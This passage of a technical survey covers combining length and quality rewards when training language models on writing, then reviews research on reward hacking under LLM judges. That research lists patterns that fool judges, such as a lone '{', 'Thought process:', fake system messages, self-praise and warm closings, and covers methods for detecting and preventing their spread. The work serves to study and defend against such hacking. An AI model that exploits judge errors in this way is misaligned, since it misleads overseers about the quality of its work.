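The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, but not writing. In the tool-use experiment, models had to call external programs correctly and in the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the right format. *Learning When to Think* (2026) recommends dropping that division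 for reasoning tasks because it can turn tiny length differences into full-size advantages. The tool-use result suggests that dropping it can hurt performance when there are several rewards.

The mathematics experiment comes closest to combining length and quality. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, followed by the percentage of responses over the limit.

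| Model and length reward | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, any answer | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, any answer | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, any answer | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, correct answers only | 55.4 / 85.6 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

With the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. When the length reward was given whether or not the answer was correct, all three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before, though accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and kept to the length limit better in all 15.

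Lowering the weight of the length reward did little to protect accuracy. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which clearly rose only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME above its level before training, although more of its answers exceeded the length limit.

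A policy learning to write stories would probably also learn the length rule first, since hitting 400 words is much easier than writing a good ending. The developer could use the same kind of gate and give the length reward only when the judge passes the story.

Other tests of GDPO had mixed results. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it in image generation to combine a checklist reward with a continuous preference score. Both measures improved, while training on either one alone made the other worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records four failed attempts at GDPO and its variants, none of which beat a single reward with gated secondary terms. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these logs are weak evidence against the method. *What Broke & Why* recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness.

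### Gates and products

The reason to multiply the length and quality scores instead of adding them is that a sum rewards length regardless of quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested both rules with rewards for brevity. With a sum, the policy quickly shortened its answers and performed much worse, whatever the weight on length. Multiplying avoided this collapse. A target of 400 words allows a less extreme shortcut than a reward for brevity, because the policy still has to write that much, but with a sum it can earn the length reward even if the writing is bad.

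Multiplication has a drawback when good stories are rare. If all the stories in a group fail, every product is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group, even about length. With a sum, it would still learn to write closer to 400 words. This matters less with several criteria, because the average verdict is rarely zero.

A product can also throw away good writing. Under the clipped linear reward, an excellent 800-word story gets zero for length and therefore zero overall. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning, limits how far most of its factors can reduce the reward. The same idea for stories could use

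$$R = q\,\big(1 - \lambda(1 - \ell)\big)$$

With λ = 0.5, the wrong length costs a story at most half its reward.

A separate penalty for short texts can end up favoring even shorter ones. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for turning page images into text, with a gate that cuts the credit for content when the output is much too short or too long. The reward also includes a direct penalty for outputs that are too long, but not for short ones, because that could leave an empty output with a higher reward than half a page of correct text.

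*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes a different limit for open-ended tasks: length may change the size of an advantage but not its sign, which quality determines. Separate normalization broke this rule in the four-story example, where it turned the good short story's quality advantage of +1 into −0.11. The method cut average response length by 28% to 32% while keeping 99% to 102% of the quality gains from training without length control. These results held for a trained reward model, a judge with a rubric and a judge without one. However, the goal was to shorten responses, and someone who asked for 400 words may not want the policy to learn from a 200-word story, however good it is.

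### LongWriter-Zero: three rewards, one average

In June 2025, Wu and colleagues applied separate normalization to long writing. They gave LongWriter-Zero three rewards:

- The length reward is the tolerance-band formula described earlier.
- The writing reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairs of texts that people had compared. It is meant to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
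- The format reward checks that the policy writes one planning section and then one answer, and penalizes repetition.

The program normalizes each reward within the group and averages the three sets of advantages:

$$A = \frac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

This is meant to keep the reward with the largest numbers from dominating. Writing quality is only one of the three terms, but a term drops out of the average when every text in the group earns the same reward for it.

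The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, a base model not tuned to follow instructions, and continued its pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, with some reports, online writing and academic papers. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO on real user requests, with 32 prompts per batch and outputs of up to 14,000 tokens. They prompted the model to plan before writing.

They tested the result on WritingBench, where a trained critic model scores texts from 1 to 10, and on Arena-Write, their own set of 100 requests. On Arena-Write, a judge compares each text with texts from six other models, and the model's wins determine its Elo rating, as in chess. The table also gives WritingBench's separate score for meeting length requirements.

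| Version | WritingBench | Length requirements | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.69 | 8.5 | 1447 |
| No continued pretraining | 8.12 | 7.4 | 1221 |
| No continued pretraining or planning | 8.04 | 7.0 | 668 |

All three versions used the same rewards, so the improvements come from planning and pretraining. Wu and colleagues never removed a reward or tried a plain sum, so the results can't show whether averaging advantages was a good choice. The reinforcement learning setup as a whole did outperform fine-tuning on example texts. Starting from the same base model, fine-tuning reached 964 on Arena-Write and reinforcement learning reached 1221. With the extra pretraining, the scores were 971 and 1447.

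The full model had the highest overall WritingBench score, but only 0.01 above Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. It scored lower than Qwen3-235B on literature and art (8.4 against 8.7) and on length requirements (8.5 against 8.8). It did better on Arena-Write, where Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 1343. The Arena-Write judge's instructions include checking whether the length meets the user's expectations, so its ratings partly reward what the training rewarded.

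In another test, GPT-4.1 compared LongWriter-Zero's responses to about 200 user requests with those of six strong models. LongWriter-Zero's win rates ranged from just over 62% to 98.2%, counting ties as half a win. Three human annotators also compared its responses with those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did but preferred LongWriter-Zero overall.

LongWriter-Zero did less well in a later test. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 82.9 out of 100 on WritingBench, just below GPT-4o's 83.4, although it had beaten GPT-4o in the original paper. On a creative writing test, LongWriter-Zero scored 61.1 and GPT-4o 80.5. The recipe seems to have worked better for reports and essays than for fiction.

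A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so writing quality affects the advantages in nearly every group. A binary judge can give every text in a group the same verdict, and then only length and format determine the update, even if the rewards are summed before advantages are computed. A developer who replaced the reward model in LongWriter-Zero's average with a binary judge would therefore need to use several criteria or discard unanimous groups. Normalizing would also be less necessary, since the verdicts and the length reward would already share a scale from 0 to 1.

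### ACE-RL: a checklist and a length band

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a reward built from a judge's verdicts. A large model turns each writing request into a checklist of what the user asked for and probably expected, with 5.5 items on average. A smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, marks each item as fully met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0), and the average is the quality reward.

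The length reward is 1 when the text is within 20% of the target length. Outside that range, it falls exponentially as exp(−0.5(δ − 0.2)), where δ is the relative length error. The final reward is the unweighted average of the length reward and the quality score.

Despite the equal weights, length has much less influence in practice because its reward falls so slowly. A 200-word story written for a 400-word request still gets 0.86 for length, and an empty response would get 0.67. Halving the story's length therefore lowers the final reward by 0.07, while failing one of 5.5 checklist items outright lowers it by 0.09. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, but this doesn't change the relative size of the two penalties.

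Chen and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for 200 steps, using groups of 32 texts. They mainly compared ACE-RL with a GRPO baseline that used the same judge but had it rate general qualities such as coherence instead of using a checklist. On WritingBench, converted to a 100-point scale, ACE-RL beat this baseline by 2.9 to 14.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.0 to 70.3 with the baseline and to 78.6 with ACE-RL. Its score for meeting length requirements rose from 55.6 to 69.8 and 77.9, respectively. Human evaluators also preferred a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ACE-RL to the untrained model and to the baseline.

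The general judge's scores varied less within a group than the checklist rewards did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge can't tell good texts from bad ones. But GRPO rescales the rewards, so a narrow spread doesn't matter if the scores rank the texts correctly. The trained models' performance is better evidence. The experiments don't separate the effects of the checklist and the length reward, so the combination rule is again untested.

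### Weights that change during training

The simplest way to vary the weights is on a schedule. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO and gradually increases the influence of one reward during training. For stories, a developer might start with quality and add length later, so that length, which is easy to earn, doesn't dominate early training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adjusts the weights according to how close the policy is to mastering each reward, and reduces to GDPO without this adjustment. The adjustment would counteract the growing hidden weight on length in the earlier example.

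RLMR (Reinforcement Learning with Mixed Rewards) sets a new penalty for every group. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, designed it for creative writing at the Chinese company Tencent. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores quality, while a second language model checks the user's explicit requirements, including word limits. A text that breaks any of them loses δ from its quality score. To push every such text below the group's average, δ must be at least

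$$\frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Here *n* is the number of texts, *k* is the number that break a requirement, *r*ₘₐₓ is the highest score among those *k* texts, and γ is the minimum amount by which they must score below the new average. In the paper's example, three texts have scores totaling 19, and one of them, with a score of 8, breaks a requirement. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. That text's score drops to 4, one point below the new average of 5.

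If every text in a group breaks a rule, the formula divides by zero. RLMR discards such groups, along with those in which all the scores are very high or very low.

Liao and colleagues say that good texts that follow the rules get positive advantages, but that mediocre ones can too. Suppose the four ghost stories must have 360 to 440 words, so A and D break the rule. With γ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.2 and the advantages are −0.13, +0.13, +1.41 and −1.41. The bad 400-word story again gets a higher advantage than the good 200-word one, because length sets the direction instead of quality. This method suits a slogan that must fit into 15 words, but it seems too harsh for a story that runs to 445.

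The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench texts out of 10. The WriteEval column gives the percentage of comparisons each version won against reference texts that experts had picked from the outputs of six strong models. The last two columns give instruction-following scores in percent.

| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
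|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Requirements only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| RLMR, basic sampling | 7.34 | 9.3 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| RLMR, full | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on either reward alone worsened what the other measured. The fixed average avoided most of this damage, and RLMR did better on all four tests. But with basic sampling, RLMR's lead on WritingBench fell from 0.80 points to 0.21, so much of the gain on that test came from how it selects groups. The paper's text gives the quality-only score as 6.35 instead of 7.05.

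Human evaluators compared results on 200 requests. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% of those with the fixed average. The paper's abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. Counting half of the remaining comparisons as wins would make sense only if all of them were ties.

### Counting length twice

A developer can give length more weight than intended by including it in both rewards. In ACE-RL, the instructions for writing a checklist require all critical aspects of the request and don't exclude length. A request for a 400-word story could therefore produce an item about the word count. If that were one of five items, length would account for 60% of the maximum reward instead of 50%. The model that estimates the target length also receives the checklist, and its instructions link more required content to a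 longer text. An unnecessary item that the story doesn't satisfy would then lower its content score and raise its target length.

The judge may also favor longer texts even when no criterion mentions length. In the RLMR experiments, training on the quality reward alone pushed the average response above 1,400 tokens. A length reward has to be steep enough to offset this preference. Suppose each extra 100 words raises a story's average verdict by 0.1, and the developer adds quality and length with equal weights. The clipped linear reward falls by 0.25 per 100 words above a 400-word target, so longer stories score lower overall. With a band of 360 to 440 words and a maximum of 2,000, the length reward falls by only 0.064 per 100 words above the band, so the policy would gain by writing past it.

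Code should check anything a program can count, because language models are unreliable at counting even their own words. A counting error is especially harmful in RLMR, where a language model checks the word limit and a single violation pushes a good story below the average. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that reason about images, divides the scoring more sensibly. For tasks that mix checkable instructions with open-ended judgment, a program checks the instructions, a judge scores the rest from 1 to 10, and each supplies half of the accuracy score.

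The developer can keep length out of the quality verdicts by removing the word count from the request shown to the judge and telling the judge to ignore length. The judge should still assess pacing, which a word count doesn't measure. A story can have exactly 400 words but spend 350 of them on the journey to the haunted house and rush the ending.

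## How training exploits a judge's errors

Suppose the judge passes a dull ghost story because its last line repeats a phrase from the first line, which the judge mistakes for an ending that grows out of an earlier detail. GRPO gives that story a high advantage, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to end on a repeated phrase. Later groups contain more of these endings, the judge passes some of them too, and each pass makes them more common. An error has no such effect if the policy never writes the kind of story that triggers it, so the damage depends on the policy as well as the judge.

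The main experiments on this process used medical and scientific questions, instruction following and mathematics. None trained a model on literary writing, so the ghost-story examples below are analogies.

### Predicting which flaw training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this mechanism into a formula. The exposure of a flaw is the number of texts per training step that the judge should wrongly reward for it:

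$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of texts per step, *p* is the share of the policy's texts that have the flaw before training, and *f* is the share of those texts that the judge wrongly passes. Suppose the policy writes 256 stories per step. If 5% of them end on a repeated phrase and the judge passes 20% of these, the exposure is 2.6. If 0.1% end with a note claiming that the opening foreshadowed everything and the judge passes 90% of these, the exposure is 0.23. The formula predicts that repeated phrases will spread first, even though the judge is far more likely to pass a story with such a note.

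Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The judge was given the correct answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it, and this verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The team took 14 such patterns from earlier papers and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them.

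The policy almost never wrote any of these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. They put each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples and rotated these rates across three versions of the policy. How often the policy wrote a pattern therefore didn't depend on how well the pattern fooled the judges.

A pattern took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone would have been correct in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based on the policy's habits alone in 2. In six other runs, the researchers used only two patterns at a time, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. The table shows three of these runs.

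| Run | Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Vague appeal to theorems | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| 3 | Vague appeal to theorems | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
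| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In the second run, the lone bracket spread first, but the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, and that pattern had replaced the bracket by the end of training. Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts which flaw spreads first but not which one eventually dominates.

Exposure also predicts roughly when the first takeover happens. The researchers' fitted curve puts it near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over within the 300 training steps. Extending the curve to an exposure of 0.5 gives about step 575, so some flaws may appear only in longer runs.

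All the takeovers happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A flawed text has a positive average advantage only if it passes more often than the policy's ordinary texts. This suggests that, for ghost stories, the criterion about the ending is most at risk, because the policy seldom meets it without exploiting a judge's error.

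Blocking a known flaw didn't help much. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern that had taken over before, but another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

A developer could run a similar check before training on stories. Lyu and colleagues needed about 4,000 sampled answers for each estimate, roughly 5% of what the policy writes during a run. But the developer would have to guess the tricks in advance, and a program can detect a lone bracket much more easily than a false foreshadowing. The evidence also comes from one small policy, and the researchers had trained the bad habits into it themselves.

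### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied flaws that are closer to matters of style. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric, which gives a clean score *q*. The other checks only for a feature that the researchers have chosen to favor, and returns *b* = 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on

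$$R = q + 0.5\,b$$

The program records *q* and *b* separately, so the researchers can see whether a rise in reward comes from better responses or from the planted bias.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions. On each task they tested four biases, one at a time: particular words or phrases (such as "empower" or "feel free"), warm closing remarks, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring responses. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

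They use the odds ratio in the table to predict how soon hacking starts. It measures how strongly the feature is associated with good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Suppose 30% of good ghost stories and 20% of weak ones mention moonlight. The odds ratio is then (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in weak responses.

| Task | Favored feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
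|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing remarks | Never | – |
| Health | Three-part format | Never | – |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score already makes features with a high odds ratio more common, which gives the biased judge more chances to reward them. This explanation fits the idea of exposure, though six runs are few for a general rule. Self-praise usually came with weaker responses, so at first the clean score discouraged it while the bias rewarded it. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without hacking,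 the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time.

Once hacking had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every case except the three-part format. That format was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread.

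The planted biases also reduced the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bias scored 47.4. Models trained with a bias scored 44.4 for particular words, 43.2 for warm closings and 36.1 for self-praise, so only self-praise made the model worse than before training. On WritingBench, the untrained model scored 4.5, the health model without a bias scored 4.1, and the one with the self-praise bias scored 3.3. Language models assigned all of these scores. On another test, Arena-Hard, the scores of some hacked models barely fell, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge for that test rewards the same features.

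### Finding hacking in the training log

In ordinary training, nobody knows the clean score, so Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could tell when hacking began without it. The agent saw each step's prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards. It compared early and late responses, guessed which feature had spread, counted how often that feature appeared at different steps, and narrowed down when its frequency started to rise.

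The best version found hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the three-part format, where the thresholds differ by up to 142 steps. On the other five runs, the average error was under 8 steps. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately, missed the hacking in three runs. A friendly closing looks normal in a single response, and the problem becomes visible only when hundreds of responses end the same way.

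The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer training on stories could easily afford a similar one. But all six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The planted features also leave obvious traces in the text. A policy that learned to write endings that only look earned would be much harder to catch by counting.

### Weak and strong judges without planted flaws

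In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the errors that judges make on their own. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. With everything else kept the same, the training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

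Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses with the same rubrics as the training judge but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had marked as failed at the previous check and now marked as passed. The exploitation rate is the share of these new passes, by weight, that all three reference judges reject.

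The first three rows of the table compare each training judge's verdicts on the untrained model's responses with the reference judges' majority verdict. The last row shows the exploitation rate during training. All figures are percentages.

| | Weak, medicine | Weak, science | Strong, medicine | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree | 82.9 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Wrong passes | 10.3 | 19.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
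| Wrong fails | 6.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Exploitation rate | 39 → 65 | 63 → 75 | 15 to 21 | 19 to 28 |

Under the weak judge in medicine, only about one verdict in ten was a wrong pass before training. Among criteria that newly passed during training, the share passed wrongly rose from 39% to almost two thirds. Some of the initial 39% may be noise, since a verdict that flips from fail to pass by chance also counts as a new pass, so the rise is more informative than the starting level. Under the strong judge, the rate did not trend upward. The weak judge did no better with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

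The weak judge's own scores rose throughout training and gave no sign of the later decline in the reference judges' score for the medical responses, which rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The HealthBench score, which came from another model acting as judge, followed the same pattern. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text). With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

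### Three kinds of wrong pass

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong passes from the four runs. They had GPT-5.4 explain each one and a smaller model sort the explanations. The ghost-story examples here are illustrations:

- **Partial match (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. "The narrator tries to escape the haunting and fails" passes because the narrator tries to escape.
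- **Implied content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the text never states. "The narrator could lose a person or thing that the story names" passes because the mood suggests a loss.
- **Loose match (29.4%).** The judge accepts something related to the criterion. "The setting is a specific place" passes because the story mentions an old house.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the same kinds of mistakes rather than new ones.

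In the most common subtype, a third of all cases, the criterion asked for two things and the response had only one. Shen and colleagues' rule that each criterion should test one thing would address this. The second kind is harder to fix for fiction. A medical answer should state its warning explicitly, but a judge that required explicit statements would penalize a good ghost story that leaves a loss unsaid.

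### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three reference judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no outside judge. It relies on the fact that a policy usually does much better on a rubric when it can see it:

1. The program shows the policy the prompt together with the rubric, and the policy writes ten responses.
2. The program calculates how probable the policy finds each response when it sees the rubric, and again when it sees only the prompt.
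3. It subtracts the first figure from the second, using the average log-probability per token.

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{prompt only}) - \ell(\text{prompt and rubric})$$

Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of response it would write if it could see it. When Δ stops rising, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric requires, even if the judge's scores are still going up.

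Across the four main runs, Δ followed the reference judges' score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Δ peaked within 100 steps of that score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. On the medical prompts with the weak judge, the version at the peak of Δ scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best version, for all three policy sizes. The version that the training judge scored highest was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

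The method depends on the policy writing good responses when it sees the rubric. In medicine it did, and the reference judges gave those responses an average score of 0.81, more than twice what training achieved without the rubric in view. A small model asked for an ending that grows out of an earlier detail may fail to write one even with the rubric in view, and Δ would then measure its progress towards a poor target. Δ also can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

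### When the rubric leaves things out

If the rubric is incomplete, a policy can raise its reward without fooling the judge. For the strong-judge medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

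The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the untrained model's and contained more false statements. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

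The judges without a rubric also had instructions that favored the untrained model. They were to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes what the rubric had encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, where physicians wrote the rubrics and faults carry more of the weight, the disagreement was much smaller, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

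A stronger judge reduced the harm without removing it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

All four original criteria for the ghost story require something to be present. A story could meet them with a first-person narrator, a busy haunting, a detailed lighthouse and an ending that brings back a lantern from the first paragraph, and still have flat sentences and no tension. Adding criteria for faults would help only with the faults the developer thinks of.

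### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric for each group of texts, so all the texts in a group are still scored on the same criteria. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still checks the omitted criteria, so the method adds no judge calls.

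In the earlier example with four weighted criteria, story B passed on its narrator and haunting and had an advantage of +0.63, while story C passed on its narrator and setting and had −0.63. If the program leaves out the haunting for one step, B's advantage becomes −1 and C's becomes +1. A story whose lead depends on a single criterion gets an unreliable signal, but a story that is better on many criteria stays ahead whichever ones the program drops. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as an established mechanism.

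Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models as a reference judge on separate tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. In ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the reference judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

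The table gives the reference judge's average score in percent between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
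| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average, and the gains on science are large enough to take seriously. The medical gains are less certain, because almost every figure comes from one training run. A repeat of the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than with the full rubric. Even where dropout helped most, on science with the 8-billion-parameter model, the score still fell by 16.4 points with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

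Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than the full rubric (27.7), probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to criteria on which the verdicts in a group differ also did worse than ordinary training (27.0). Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

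They also tried dropping similar criteria together. If two criteria reward the same thing and the program drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the shortcut. Dropping them together removes both half the time. In the reported comparisons, this raised the reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

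These rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average. Because three criteria must remain, dropout could remove only one at a time from a rubric of four. A rubric for short fiction would therefore need more criteria for dropout to have much effect.

A developer can also try to repair the rubric before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, have a language model write a response that passes every criterion but is still seriously flawed. The same model, with a separate prompt for each step, then checks whether the flaw is real and, if so, revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it passes because the original rubric checked only the name of the capital.

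The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy at picking the better of two responses across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 72.1% for an equal-weight version of Shen and colleagues' splitting method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. A model could certainly write a dull story that meets all four criteria, but it would be harder to name what the story lacks in a way that a judge can check.

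### Stronger and more varied judges

Using a stronger judge has the best evidence behind it, since it kept the exploitation rate from rising in both medicine and science, while the rate kept climbing with a weaker judge. The strong judge scored only four to six points higher when Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong one 80.2 and 80.1.

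The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the strong training judge. This makes the remaining exploitation under that judge, 15% to 28% of new passes, harder to interpret. Some of it is probably real, but some may be disagreement between equally good judges.

A judge's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to its safety. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check answers with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, patterns came to dominate the policy's answers in all three training runs with the fine-tuned judge and in only one with the original. The safest judge in their main comparison was also the smallest, with half a billion parameters, and it almost never accepted any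 of the patterns.

Cost limits which judge a developer can use for training, because training needs a verdict on every text at every step. The reference judge in the dropout experiments costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Periodic checks by a few expensive judges are more affordable, and using models from different developers is meant to keep the judges from making the same mistakes.

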